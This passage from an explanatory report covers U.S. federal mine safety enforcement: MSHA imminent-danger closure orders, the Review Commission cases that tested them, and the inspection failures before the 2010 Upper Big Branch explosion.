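MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set* lists every imminent-danger order since January 2000, except those the agency later vacated. MSHA's yearly summaries don't count these orders separately. The closest figure, in MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025*, is for "elevated enforcement actions", which the summary doesn't define. The term presumably covers the various withdrawal orders and unwarrantable-failure citations.

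| Fiscal year | Citations and orders | Elevated enforcement actions | Elevated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 99,541 | 1,986 | 2.0% |
| 2020 | 82,781 | 1,690 | 2.0% |
| 2021 | 76,983 | 1,462 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 85,716 | 1,949 | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 94,045 | 2,064 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 94,352 | 2,079 | 2.2% |
| 2025 | 87,372 | 1,777 | 2.0% |

Unwarrantable-failure citations and orders made up 0.72 percent of all citations in 2023, or about 680, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins' *A Look Back and a Look at What's Ahead*. If MSHA's elevated category includes both these and imminent-danger orders, subtracting the 680 leaves at most about 1,400 imminent-danger orders, or one for every nine mines. The real number is probably well below that, because some of the remainder must be for missed deadlines and untrained miners.

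Even at mines that MSHA targets for inspection because of a history of violations, accidents or other serious concerns, imminent-danger orders are a small part of what inspectors issue. In September 2024, inspectors found 112 violations at eight such mines and issued one imminent-danger order, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Identifies 112 Violations Throughout September 2024 Impact Inspections* (2024).

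Inspectors can close a mine on the spot, but they don't seem to do it often. We can't tell from the numbers how much of this is restraint. An operator who knows about this power may pull people out as soon as an inspector looks concerned, and if the danger is gone before the inspector issues an order, the totals don't include it. Inspectors may also miss dangers or hesitate to act. And the totals count an order that gets one miner off a roof for five minutes the same as one that empties a coal mine for a month.

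Inspectors used to take elevated action much more often. The total peaked at 7,766 in fiscal 1988, or 4.8 percent of citations and orders, and reached 6,037 in fiscal 2010, the year of the Upper Big Branch explosion. Coal mines accounted for 92 percent of elevated actions in 1984 but only 24 percent in 2025, partly because there are fewer coal mines. Inspectors also now take elevated action less often per hour of inspection at coal mines than at other mines, where the rate in fiscal 2025 was about two and a half times as high, based on the inspection hours MSHA reports. Each coal mine gets far more inspection time, so there may be less left to find in any given hour.

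Withdrawal orders rarely concern the slow hazards, such as dust, that cause lung disease. In *MSHA December Stakeholder Meeting*, the MSHA administrator Goepfert (2023) reported 21 health-related orders in fiscal 2023 for failure to correct a violation and none for unwarrantable failure. MSHA found 274 overexposures it could enforce against in its dust samples that year.

The pattern-of-violations order has the most uneven record of the orders in the table, and it is the only one that can't begin until a district manager acts. MSHA issued no pattern notices during President Trump's first term, according to the mining lawyer Scala (2025) in *MSHA's New Administration & 2026 Outlook*, and by December 2025 only one was still in force. MSHA took at least 1,690 elevated actions of all kinds in each fiscal year from 2017 to 2020. Pattern notices are rare under any administration, so this is a small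 sample, but a change of leadership seems able to stop the order that depends on managers while inspectors continue to issue the rest.

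## How a closure order is challenged, and what a wrong one costs

Even if the quarry operator's own engineer examines the cracked face and concludes that the rock is sound, the operator still has to keep people out. It has 30 days to ask the Mine Review Commission to cancel or change the order. Under the U.S. Code, the miners' representative has the same right, and can also object when an inspector relaxes or ends an order. A union that thinks the inspector let people back under the face too early can ask the Commission to reinstate the closure.

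If an inspector looks at the crack and issues no order, the miners can ask MSHA for another inspection, but section 107(e) of the Mine Act gives them no right to appeal.

### The hearing, and the wait

At the Commission, an administrative law judge, who holds trials inside an agency, hears the witnesses and rules on the order. The losing side can then petition the commissioners, who choose which cases to review, and after them a federal court of appeals. The Code requires the Commission to offer a hearing "forthwith" and to do whatever is necessary to speed up the case. In one fast case, a judge heard Utah Power & Light's challenge in July 1990, a week after the inspector issued the order, and ruled the following month.

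Neither the Commission nor a court can suspend the order while the challenge is pending. In most disputes with a government agency, a company can ask a judge for temporary relief by showing that it will probably win and that waiting would do it serious harm. Congress ruled that out for imminent-danger orders. A judge who suspects partway through the hearing that the inspector was wrong must still finish it and make findings before lifting the order. Congress presumably thought it was worse to let people work under a rock face that might fall than to lose a week's stone production unnecessarily. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement under the strip-mining law, which provided a prompt hearing after the closure.

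The fastest way to get a closure order lifted or eased is often through the inspector. At Wyoming Fuel's Golden Eagle Mine in Colorado, an inspector issued an order over methane at 8:10 one morning in June 1990 and changed it by 2:30 that afternoon to allow mining once the gas fell below 1 percent. An operator can also fix what the inspector objected to, which ends the closure but doesn't settle whether the inspector was right. Utah Power & Light modified its equipment and was able to use it again after eight weeks, more than a year before the Commission decided that MSHA should never have ordered it out of service.

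### How near the danger has to be

Most of these disputes are about the meaning of "imminent". The Mine Act defines an imminent danger as one that could kill or seriously harm someone before the operator can fix it, and it puts no limit on how long the fix may take. Read literally, the definition would cover a hazard that takes six months to fix and will probably kill someone within five months. Operators in the 1970s argued instead that an inspector could act only when death or injury was immediate.

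The appeals courts rejected the operators' reading. In *Eastern Associated Coal* (1974), the Fourth Circuit asked whether the condition could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously hurt a miner if normal mining continued before anyone corrected it. The Seventh Circuit held in *Freeman Coal* the same year that the danger need not be immediate, so long as it required miners to leave immediately, as Jordan, Cohen and Nakamura recount in *Secretary of Labor v. Knife River Construction*. For example, a roof may not be about to fall, but if it could fall at some point during the shift, nobody should stay under it while the crew fetches timber.

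In *Old Ben* (1975), the Seventh Circuit again refused to limit inspectors to immediate dangers. The Commission has since also relied on that decision in saying that it should uphold an inspector's order unless he abused his discretion.

Even an honest and careful inspector can commit an "abuse of discretion" by misreading the law. The Secretary of Labor has to prove, on the balance of the evidence, that the inspector reasonably concluded there was an imminent danger, given what he knew or could readily have found out. The inspector's sincere belief isn't enough, because a judge asks whether it was objectively reasonable and whether he investigated as far as the circumstances allowed, which may mean a few seconds if miners are working beside explosive gas.

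This test favors inspectors because their decision is reviewed as of the moment they made it, so an order can be upheld even if the inspector was wrong about the rock.

The Commission narrowed the power somewhat in *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991) by requiring an inspector to have good reason to think the condition could kill or badly hurt someone "within a short period of time". The commissioners worried about losing the difference between an imminent danger and a "significant and substantial" violation, which the operator normally gets time to correct. The Labor Department later argued that the Act contains no such time limit. In two 2015 decisions the commissioners left that argument unresolved, because the orders would have stood under either reading.

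### Orders that the Commission struck down

The Utah Power & Light order concerned two diesel scoops, each about 30 feet long and 20 tons, with the driver's cab on one side. In one test, a miner walked alongside a scoop, four feet from the side opposite the cab, and the driver could not see him for about 24 feet. The scoops had been in some 15 accidents in five years, though none had caused an injury that made a miner miss work. After a union complaint, an inspector visited in May 1990, found that the company was dealing with the problem, and issued no citation or order. MSHA's district manager then told a second inspector to check again, and in July that inspector ordered both scoops out of the mine.

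By then the company had fitted brighter lights, banned parking in the haulage tunnels, and told drivers of small vehicles to pull over whenever a scoop approached. Most of its pickups carried strobe lights, and the rest used portable flashers. Every accident on record had happened before these changes. The commissioners also pointed out that the scoop in the underground test was parked partway through a turn, and that the driver of a moving scoop would have finished the turn and seen what was there.

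They accepted that the scoops were hazardous and suggested that the inspector could have issued a notice requiring specific precautions. The inspector's concern was also reasonable, since strobe lights and horns don't remove a blind spot and only help if people use them every time. But he needed evidence that someone was likely to be hurt soon, and there was little in the company's recent record.

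The Wyoming Fuel order was a clearer mistake. A foreman had found methane above 1.5 percent in a return entry, a tunnel that carries used air out of the workings. Methane explodes at concentrations between 5 and 15 percent. According to Ezel's *Wyoming Fuel Company*, the foreman had already sent the miners out and posted the entrance to keep them out, and a mechanic was on his way to cut the power. The inspector measured 1.7 percent and issued an imminent-danger order anyway. He testified that 1.5 percent in a return entry was not in itself an imminent danger, but that he believed a safety rule required him to issue the order.

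That rule requires the operator to withdraw miners at 1.5 percent, and this operator had done so. The judge found no imminent danger in the ordinary sense but upheld the order because of the rule. In August 1991 the commissioners reversed him. They held that an inspector could issue this kind of order only after finding an imminent danger for himself, and that this inspector had not done so.

MSHA made a similar mistake at Cumberland Coal Resources. It had directed an inspector to issue an order whenever methane passed 4.5 percent at certain measuring points, and he did so on two days. In 2006 the Commission struck down both orders because he had not investigated the danger or used his own judgment, and the Third Circuit agreed in 2008. In *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc*, commissioners later disagreed about how broadly the ruling applied. Two stressed that the measuring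 points were in the gob, the mined-out area where nobody works, while two others thought the failure to investigate was what mattered.

So MSHA can train its inspectors, but its legal position is weak if it sets a number that decides for them in advance. Its current instruction on poisonous air, which requires an order above a set concentration, might be open to the same objection. An operator would have a harder case there, though, because air that is immediately dangerous to life is strong evidence of an imminent danger, unlike 1.7 percent methane in an empty tunnel.

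### Orders that the Commission upheld

In September 2015 the Commission upheld two closure orders at the same Alabama coal mine, one easily and the other by three votes to two. Both concerned methane above 5 percent in a hole in the roof.

The easy case began in February 2011, when an inspector found 5.6 percent methane about 40 feet from where miners were about to cut coal. Ten to twelve people were in the section, and a crew some 25 feet from the gas was preparing to bolt loose rock, work that would have thrown sparks. The mine had had a series of methane ignitions, including one elsewhere that day. Jim Walter Resources argued that it had already ordered miners out, as a federal safety standard required, so the inspector's order added nothing. In *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc*, Commissioners Young, Nakamura and Althen replied that the company had had no plans to delay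 production until the inspector found the gas. The other two commissioners agreed with the result.

The closer case came from August 2012. The hole, about seven feet long, five feet wide and two feet deep, was above a crosscut, a short passage linking two tunnels. Miners stored supplies in the crosscut, but nobody was working there. The inspector feared that a supply vehicle without explosion-proof parts might drive through and ignite the gas. The company had taken the vehicle out of service for a minor oil leak, and it was at least 200 feet away.

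Nakamura thought the inspector's fear was reasonable. The company was free to put the vehicle back to work, and the inspector couldn't tell how much gas was at the top of the hole because his detector had exceeded its range before reaching it. Commissioners Mary Lu Jordan and Robert Cohen would have gone further and allowed an order whenever an inspector finds explosive methane where miners normally work or travel, even with nothing nearby to ignite it.

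Commissioners Michael Young and William Althen dissented. They wrote that for the gas to explode, someone would have had to return the vehicle to service and drive it into a passage already closed under the safety rules. The vehicle would then have had to spark directly under the hole, and the spark would have had to travel several feet upward. The crew had cleared the gas in under twenty minutes by extending a ventilation curtain. The dissenters quoted a recent appeals court opinion describing the power as "an emergency blunderbuss, unsubtle and extreme".

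The dissenters have the better argument about the vehicle. Their point about the twenty minutes is weaker, because the inspector could see the curtain but couldn't know how much gas it had to clear. Jordan and Cohen's rule would be simpler to apply underground, because an inspector standing under explosive gas wouldn't have to work out which machine might ignite it. However, only two commissioners supported the rule.

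The Commission split the same way in June 2016 over a scraper, a large earthmoving machine, at Knife River's sand and gravel mine in California. An inspector asked the driver to stop the scraper on a slope of 12 to 14 percent while it was carrying 70,000 pounds. It did not stop until it reached the bottom, and the driver then continued toward the waste dump. The inspector told the foreman and the safety manager to halt the scraper, but they had left their radios behind. The driver, unaware of the order, dumped his load, came back two or three minutes later and parked. A mechanic repaired the brakes on the spot.

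Young and Althen argued that the scraper had crept down at two miles an hour, between banks that would have kept it on the road. The driver testified that he had never been in danger and could have stopped at any time by lowering the cutting blade. Young and Althen also asked why an inspector who feared for the driver's life hadn't made someone run for a radio. Jordan and colleagues answered that the inspector had already given the order and had been worried about the next stretch, where the scraper would travel faster without barriers beside it. Both sides have a point, because he gave the order promptly but it had no effect on the scraper for the two or three minutes that mattered.

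The judge in that case had also ruled that the bad brakes were not a "significant and substantial" violation. This did not contradict the imminent danger order, because the order and the citation raised separate questions. He judged the order by what an inspector could reasonably have believed as the scraper drove away. For the citation, he weighed all the evidence himself, including the driver's later testimony that a device on the engine had kept the machine under control.

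### Who pays for a mistake

The mine operator bears most of the cost of a wrong closure order. It loses the closed area's production and still owes wages to the miners sent home. Under the U.S. Code's *Entitlement of miners to full compensation*, miners who lose work because of a closure are owed their normal pay for the rest of that shift. If the order is still in force when the next shift begins, the miners on that shift get up to four hours' pay. They keep the money whatever a judge later decides about the order.

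Suppose the order stops twelve people at the quarry with five hours left in their shift, and another twelve arrive the next morning to find the face still closed. The operator owes the first crew a total of 60 hours of pay and the second crew up to 48. If the closure continues and the crack had a natural cause, the operator owes nothing more under this provision, and the miners lose wages too. They can collect up to a week's pay each only if MSHA closed the area because the operator broke a safety standard. That payment comes after a hearing and once the order is final, so an operator that gets the order struck down shouldn't have to make it.

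Miners who claim pay under the Act have to show that the order kept them from working. After a fatal accident in March 1980, miners at an Eastern Associated mine left under a clause in their union contract that provided for an unpaid memorial period, and MSHA issued its order afterwards. The Commission ruled in *Local Union No. 781 v. Eastern Associated Coal Corp* (1981) that the company owed them nothing under the Act. The case involved an accident order and unusual facts. If the same reasoning applied whenever miners left first, an operator might save some wages by clearing an area before the inspector could write an order. That would be a useful incentive for safety, but the miners would lose pay.

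These claims can take years too. The miners' union sought pay after a methane order at Island Creek's VP 8 Mine in Virginia, and a judge denied the claim in October 1999. The Commission sent the case back for reconsideration in July 2000 (Marks and Riley, 2000, *United Mine Workers of America v. Island Creek Coal Company*).

An operator that wins clears its record and can reopen its mine if it hasn't already, but the Mine Act provides no compensation for lost production. Small companies that beat a federal agency can sometimes recover their lawyers' fees under the Equal Access to Justice Act, if the agency's position wasn't substantially justified. A suit for damages would probably fail, because federal law generally protects the government from claims over its officials' discretionary decisions. The House sponsors of the OSH bill had offered employers some compensation for work that a court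 wrongly stopped, but mine operators have never had an equivalent.

Defying the order costs the operator more than obeying it, even if the order is wrong. Besides facing fines and possible imprisonment, the operator must pay twice the usual wages to every miner who should have been out of the area, for as long as the defiance lasts. The official guide *What are my wage rights as a miner?* calls this double pay, and makes an exception for miners who are correcting the hazard. Miners have 90 days to claim it. If the Secretary gets an injunction to enforce the order, the injunction normally stays in force until every challenge to the order is over, though the court that granted it can lift it sooner.

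### How long a ruling takes

Five of the orders described above give some idea of the delay.

| Operator | Order | Judge upheld it | Commissioners ruled | Time from order to final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming Fuel | June 1990 | August 1990 | August 1991: struck down | 14 months |
| Utah Power & Light | July 1990 | August 1990 | October 1991: struck down | 15 months |
| Jim Walter, 5.6% methane | February 2011 | December 2011 | September 2015: upheld | About 4½ years |
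| Jim Walter, crosscut | August 2012 | January 2014 | September 2015: upheld | About 3 years |
| Knife River | May 2013 | August 2014 | June 2016: upheld | About 3 years |

The closures were much shorter. The Wyoming Fuel order lasted nine days and the Utah order lasted eight weeks, while the crews dealt with the 2012 methane and the scraper's brakes almost at once. An operator whose mine is running again has little reason to press for a fast hearing, which may explain why judges took ten months or more over the later cases. The Commission was also still working through a backlog. In 2010 it had more than 17,500 cases of all kinds waiting for judges, compared with an average of about 1,400 in the early 2000s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). Reducing the backlog took roughly four years and extra money from Congress.

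It is harder to tell how often operators win. The cases that reached the commissioners are not a fair sample, since most operators probably fix the problem and drop the dispute. MSHA's public list of imminent-danger orders leaves out cancelled orders, so a researcher can't use it to calculate an error rate. The low number of published reversals is weak evidence that inspectors are usually right, because there may be few reversals only because few operators think a ruling a year or more later is worth the legal fees.

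### A commission with one member

For most of 2025 and 2026, the Commission had barely enough members to decide cases. Ballotpedia's *Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* showed three of the five seats filled in June 2025. The Senate confirmed a fourth commissioner, Marco Rajkovich, that October, according to Congress.wiki's *PN55-35*.

In May 2026 the Trump administration fired Commissioner Moshe Marvit, whose term had two years left. The Mine Act allows the president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House alleged none of these, according to Barab (2026). Marvit sued to get his job back. Jordan's and Timothy Baker's terms ended on August 30, which left Rajkovich as the only commissioner unless the Senate confirmed someone new in time. In September the Mine Review Commission posted a notice that it would resume reviewing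 cases once it had a quorum again.

Accounts differ on whether the Commission needs two or three commissioners to decide an appeal, but one is too few on either account. The mining lawyer Willa Perlmutter says two in her North American Mining column, *Fun and games at the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission*. Barab says three, and the Commission's history supports him. When two terms ended in August 2018 and left two commissioners, it could no longer decide appeals, according to the National Law Review's *Mine Safety Commission Loses Quorum to Decide Cases* (2018). It had to wait until after the Senate confirmed three members in March 2019. It lost its quorum again under President Biden, until the Senate confirmed Jordan and Baker.

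A judge can still hold the first hearing when the Commission lacks a quorum, and that hearing is what an operator with a closed mine needs most. But the administration also reduced the number of judges. It closed the Commission's Pittsburgh office and laid off a judge there, and Perlmutter counts only two judges and an acting chief judge left, down from a high of about 24. The caseload is much lighter than in 2010, with about 2,400 new cases in 2025 according to Bloomberg Government, so a judge may still be able to hear an urgent challenge quickly. During a lapse in federal funding in February 2026, the Commission kept hearing disputes that arose from a mine emergency or in which delay would seriously endanger lives or property. Challenges to some closure orders would presumably qualify, but it's less clear that a challenge would if the operator were losing only production.

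Opponents of agency courts have also argued that the Commission's authority is unconstitutional. One such challenge failed on procedural grounds in August 2026 (Guillén, 2026, *Challenge to mine safety commission fizzles on procedural grounds*), so it left the constitutional question undecided.

The missing quorum matters most to an operator that loses its first hearing. Judges had upheld both of the orders against Wyoming Fuel and Utah Power & Light that the Commission struck down in 1991. If the Commission had had only one member then, nobody at the agency could have reversed those rulings, and the companies would have had to hope that a court of appeals would take their cases.

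## Upper Big Branch: strong powers and 29 deaths

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia on April 5, 2010, killed 29 miners and seriously injured two others. It was the worst American coal mine disaster in forty years. Performance Coal Company, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, ran the mine. Inspectors had issued more than sixty withdrawal orders there since the start of 2009, but they missed most of the danger. In the Utah Power & Light and Wyoming Fuel cases, inspectors made the opposite mistake and found an imminent danger where there was none.

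### How the explosion spread

The explosion began with a small amount of burning gas, according to the summary of MSHA's accident investigation. The crew was using a longwall system, in which a rotating cutter called a shearer moves back and forth along a wall of coal that can be more than 1,000 feet long. Air flows along the wall and leaves through a tunnel at the far end called the tailgate. A roof fall had partly blocked the tailgate, so methane seeping from cracks in the floor collected there. The company's roof plan required two rows of extra supports in that tunnel, but it had installed only one.

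Shortly before 3 p.m. the shearer was cutting sandstone as well as coal. Two of its bits had worn flat and seven water nozzles were missing. Worn bits can leave streaks of very hot metal on rock, and water from the nozzles is supposed to cool them. The methane caught fire, and the crew switched off the shearer and began to leave. About two minutes later the flame reached a larger pocket of gas, which exploded.

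That gas would soon have burned up, but the blast threw coal dust into the air and the dust exploded too. Mine operators prevent this by spreading enough rock dust, usually crushed limestone, over the coal dust that the mixture can't burn. Performance Coal had spread far too little, and the explosion killed miners as far as 5,000 feet from where it began. *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, by MSHA investigators Page, Watkins and colleagues, reports that 90.5 percent of the 1,353 dust samples from the affected area failed the safety standard.

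### What inspectors had already done

The table shows what inspectors issued at the mine in the fifteen months before the explosion. The figures come from MSHA's review of its own conduct (MSHA 2012) and leave out anything the agency later vacated.

| Action | 2009 | 2010, to April 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citations | 460 | 117 |
| Unwarrantable-failure citations | 1 | 0 |
| Withdrawal orders for unwarrantable failure | 49 | 6 |
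| Withdrawal orders for a missed deadline | 4 | 1 |
| Withdrawal orders for untrained miners | 1 | 0 |
| Orders controlling the mine after an accident | 1 | 0 |
| Imminent-danger orders | 1 | 0 |
| All citations and orders | 517 | 124 |

Only one of the 63 orders was for imminent danger, which wasn't unusual. Inspectors issued 360 imminent-danger orders at American coal mines in the eighteen months before the explosion, about one for every 430 citations and orders. A second one at Upper Big Branch would have put the mine above that average.

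Inspectors were strict with this mine by other measures. In fiscal 2009 it received more unwarrantable-failure citations and orders than any other mine in the country. In the last six months, inspectors found such violations there at more than nine times the average hourly rate for other longwall mines. Regular inspections took about 2,090 hours from January 2009 onward, according to Page and colleagues' quarterly figures, and inspectors made 40 extra visits because of the mine's methane.

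MSHA counted 29 inspection days at the mine in roughly the month before the explosion, with each inspector's day counted separately. Sixteen of those days were in areas the explosion later reached. One inspector was underground on April 5, the day of the explosion, about four miles from where it began, and left before it happened.

Inspectors had even shut down the longwall for two days. On March 9, MSHA sent people into three sections at once to check the ventilation, and a specialist found a wall where there should have been an adjustable opening. The wall kept fresh air out of the tailgate, so the specialist issued an unwarrantable-failure order that stopped the longwall. On March 11, the company submitted a change to its ventilation plan, MSHA approved it the same day, and an inspector checked the tailgate and lifted the order. The explosion started in the same area 25 days later.

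MSHA had the authority to stop the longwall, and one of its specialists used it without waiting for a judge. But the order covered one ventilation fault and ended once the company corrected it, although the tailgate still had only half of its extra roof supports.

### Warnings passed underground

A closure order depends on what the inspector sees, and Performance Coal worked to control that. Federal law prohibits advance notice of an inspection. Miners told Page and colleagues that guards at the gate still reported each inspector's arrival and dispatchers then alerted the crews underground. Several dispatchers said senior managers had ordered them to do this.

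The crews used the time to spread rock dust, hang ventilation curtains properly and redirect air toward the section the inspector was heading for. That sometimes left less air for miners elsewhere. If a crew couldn't fix a hazard in time, the foreman stopped production, and the inspector arrived at an idle section. In October 2011 a jury convicted the mine's former security chief of lying to investigators about the practice and of obstructing justice by ordering the disposal of documents.

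Some inspectors knew or suspected that guards were announcing their arrival. Two told the internal review that they had heard a guard do so, and one of them recalled the words "MSHA on property" over the radio. That inspector and a colleague told a guard to stop, but nobody issued a citation. MSHA cited coal operators for advance notice only three times nationwide in the eighteen months before the explosion. Its manual required staff to keep inspections secret but did not explain what counted as a violation by an operator.

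Miners could have used a hotline to tell MSHA what the inspectors weren't seeing, and the law protected them from retaliation, but nobody had complained to the agency about the mine since June 2006. Many believed they would lose their jobs if they did. One foreman testified about another foreman, Dean Jones, who died in the explosion. He said the superintendent had shouted at Jones for stopping production to fix the ventilation, and had passed on a threat from the company's president to get rid of the whole crew.

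### Hazards in the books

Coal mine operators must examine the mine before and during each shift and record every hazard in a book that inspectors and miners can read. Performance Coal kept that book as well as internal production and maintenance reports. According to MSHA, the company recorded hazards in the internal reports that it left out of the official book, including the removal of water sprays from the shearer. An inspector who relied on the official book would have been misled about conditions in the mine.

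The second set of records is the best-known part of the story, but it explains less than it seems to, because the official book also recorded serious problems. In the four months before the explosion, it listed hundreds of occasions when conveyor belts needed cleaning or rock dusting, with no sign that anyone had done the work. MSHA inspected belts 25 times in that period. Company examiners had reported a hazard just before 19 of those inspections, but inspectors issued a citation for it in only six of them. MSHA's reviewers concluded that inspectors hadn't made good use of the book.

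The director of the research institute NIOSH chose four experts to check the internal review. In the Independent Assessment Panel's *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), they agreed that concealment had made inspections harder, but added that the company did not and could not hide the coal dust throughout the mine or the missing roof supports.

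### Faults that inspectors missed or underrated

Inspectors went through the longwall tailgate four times after MSHA approved the requirement for extra supports in December 2009, but none of them noticed that a row of supports was missing. They also issued no citation for coal dust in the tailgate, where rock dusting needs to be continuous because the air carries coal dust there from the shearer. The district's inspectors told reviewers that they had never heard of continuous dusting, and MSHA's procedures didn't mention it.

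MSHA had figures showing the mine was getting worse. Inspectors regularly took dust samples from newly mined areas. At Upper Big Branch, the share that met the standard fell from 90 percent in fiscal 2005 to 39 percent in the first half of fiscal 2010, while the national share rose. But the agency had no report that would warn managers when a mine was getting worse, so each bad result led to a separate citation.

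Those citations were slow and mild. On average a month passed between sampling and citation, and the laboratory accounted for about twenty days of that. The company then took an average of fifteen days to fix the problem. MSHA extended one deadline by eighteen days because the inspector was injured, and another by ten because the company's dusting machine had broken down. In eighteen months inspectors issued eight citations for too little rock dust. On four, they wrote that the likely injury would cause no lost working days and affect one person. The company paid $13,026 for all eight.

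To close the mine over dust alone, inspectors could have used an unwarrantable-failure order, which doesn't require an imminent danger. They had already issued dozens of these orders at the mine, and after the explosion they put half of the 42 rock-dust violations they found outside the area damaged by the explosion in the same category. An imminent-danger order might have been hard to defend, because coal dust can lie on the floor for months without harming anyone, and the Mine Review Commission tends to look for injury within a short time.

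### Penalties that waited for a ruling

Challenging a withdrawal order doesn't delay it, but challenging a citation can put off the fine and anything that depends on the mine's record. After Congress and MSHA raised penalties in 2006 and 2007, coal operators contested far more violations. The number awaiting a decision rose from 2,181 in January 2006 to 58,157 in April 2010. On the day of the explosion, 366 of Upper Big Branch's violations, some dating from June 2006, were still in dispute, with nearly $1.2 million in proposed penalties.

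The delay mattered most for the pattern-of-violations sanction, under which every new "significant and substantial" violation leads to a withdrawal order. Inspectors were finding these violations so often at Upper Big Branch that the sanction would probably have led to one or two closures a week. But MSHA counted only violations that had become final when it screened mines for the sanction, so an operator could delay it by contesting citations.

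Upper Big Branch had already avoided a pattern notice once. In December 2007 MSHA warned the company that the mine might have a pattern and told it to cut its rate of these violations by 30 percent. The company cut the rate by 51 percent over the next three months, and MSHA did not pursue the matter. By 2009 unwarrantable failures had reached a record for the mine.

The mine should have been on the list again after the screening that covered the two years to August 2009, but a mistake in MSHA's computer program left out eight of its citations. An official discovered the mistake a week after the explosion. It probably did not keep the mine open, though news reports implied that it did, because being listed would have brought another warning and another few months to improve. By January 2012 MSHA had sent 94 such warnings to 80 coal operators, and only two of those operators had received pattern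 notices that remained in effect. Both notices came in April 2011, a year after the explosion, and no mine had faced the full sanction in the 33 years before the explosion.

Since 2006, MSHA had also been able to seek up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation, a reckless or repeated failure to fix a known and serious hazard. Eight orders at Upper Big Branch, all for failing to follow the ventilation plan, met the criteria for headquarters to consider such a penalty, but the district sent none of them on. Because it was short of staff, the district also skipped six investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the rules.

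### Massey's explanation

Massey argued that a huge, sudden inflow of natural gas through the mine floor had fueled the explosion, that coal dust had played little part, and that no ordinary precaution would have helped. It also complained that MSHA had forced it to make ventilation changes that left the mine less safe. If Massey's gas theory were right, the failure to spread rock dust would still have been a serious violation, but it would not have caused the 29 deaths.

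Page and colleagues agreed that methane had probably come from the floor but disputed the amount. Enough methane to carry flame through the whole area would have produced much higher pressures than the damage showed. It would also have sent flame along the longwall, where they found only limited heating. Instruments detected little methane before or after the explosion, and earlier gas releases at the mine, in 2003 and 2004, had been small and local. Many of the dust samples contained coke, which forms when coal burns with too little air, so coal dust had clearly burned. The Independent Assessment Panel put the first pocket of methane at several hundred cubic feet, about enough to fill a small bedroom.

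The physical evidence against Massey's theory is strong because it comes from several independent kinds of measurement. MSHA's answer to the complaint about ventilation is weaker because it comes from MSHA employees reviewing their colleagues' work. They found no sign that the district had unduly influenced the company's plans.

### Whom the investigators blamed

All the official investigations held the company mainly responsible. They differed over how much MSHA could have done. MSHA's accident investigators called the company's unlawful practices the root cause and left the agency's own performance to the internal review. That review listed dozens of lapses by MSHA staff but found no evidence that the lapses had caused the explosion.

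West Virginia's governor appointed a separate panel under Davitt McAteer, a former head of federal mine safety. The subtitle of the panel's report, *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), calls the explosion "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices." The panel placed the ultimate responsibility on the mine's management, according to EHS Today's *Report Slams Massey Energy for Its Role in Upper Big Branch Mine* (2011), and described a company "where deviation became the norm," as quoted in PBS's *Report on Mine Disaster Blames a Corporate Culture That Overlooked Safety* (2011). It also harshly criticized the regulators, writing that MSHA had "failed its duty as the watchdog for coal miners" and blaming weak state enforcement on poor funding and a lack of political support, according to KUNC's *Report Blasts Massey for Deviance in Safety Culture* (2011). The state mine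 agency published its own findings later and issued 253 violations, according to EHS Today's *West Virginia Mine Agency Releases Upper Big Branch Report*.

The panel chosen by NIOSH's director accepted that MSHA hadn't caused the explosion, but it thought the internal reviewers had asked too narrow a question by comparing what inspectors did with what the manuals required. The panel asked whether better enforcement would have prevented the explosion, and considered each stage in turn. It thought inspectors could not have prevented the first spark, since bits wear out within a shift and longwalls have about 14 such ignitions a year nationwide. If an inspector had noticed the missing roof supports, the roof fall would have been less likely and the gas might not have built up. If inspectors had acted on the coal dust, the company would have treated it or "the mine would have been idled."

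The panel's argument about the dust is more convincing than its argument about the roof supports. Inspectors had months to notice the dust, and enough rock dust would have stopped the explosion from spreading however it had started. The panel writes in its summary that a roof fall would have been "unlikely" if inspectors had done their job, but in the body of the report it writes only "less likely." It concludes, with suitable caution, that timely enforcement would have reduced the chance of the explosion and possibly prevented it.

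### Authority, detection, judgment and will

MSHA had the authority to close dangerous parts of the mine, but its authority over prevention had gaps. No rule required operators to test their own dust, and Performance Coal never did. The standard also allowed more coal dust in tunnels carrying fresh air than in those carrying used air. In the area that exploded, 46 of the samples that had passed would have failed if the stricter limit had applied everywhere.

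Inspectors failed to detect the missing roof supports, most of the dust and the poor training. More than 100 miners at Upper Big Branch had inadequate training or none, and inspectors didn't realize it even though they looked at the records in all six regular inspections. In September 2009 an inspector did order miners out because 40 people hadn't learned to use the mine's air-monitoring system. He let them back after seeing completed forms, without asking how the company had taught them. Investigators later concluded that the training had been too short.

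Inexperience probably explains much of this. All but one of the lead inspectors had joined MSHA after 2006. The most experienced had been there for 52 months and the least for 13. They had to follow more than 4,500 pages of MSHA instructions. The internal reviewers blamed earlier budget cuts, which GBH's *Mine Safety Agency Reports Failures Before Deadly Explosion* (2012) traces to the George W. Bush administration. The Independent Assessment Panel doubted that money alone would solve the problem. It thought few people could succeed at a job that might involve checking several hundred items in one inspection.

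Inspectors showed poor judgment when they found a hazard and underrated it, as when they wrote four rock-dust citations predicting no lost working days. Failures of will are harder to prove, but how inspectors handled advance notice looks like one, because they heard the warnings and had the power to issue a citation. The pattern sanction is a clearer case, because MSHA itself had chosen to count only final violations and to warn operators first, and it could change both rules without going to Congress.

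More willingness to issue orders would not have been enough. In January 2006 a fire killed two miners at Aracoma, another Massey mine in the same MSHA district, where inspectors had found no unwarrantable failures in more than four years. The district learned from this and became one of the toughest in the country. Its inspectors issued many orders at Upper Big Branch, but mostly for conditions other than those that killed people.

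### What changed afterward

MSHA soon began impact inspections, in which a team of experienced staff makes a surprise visit to a mine with a poor record. By the end of 2011 it had carried out 387 and found almost 7,700 violations. It was still using them in September 2024. In August 2010 it also told operators that warning crews about an inspector was illegal even after the inspection had begun. It let inspectors refuse to wear electronic trackers that could reveal their position underground.

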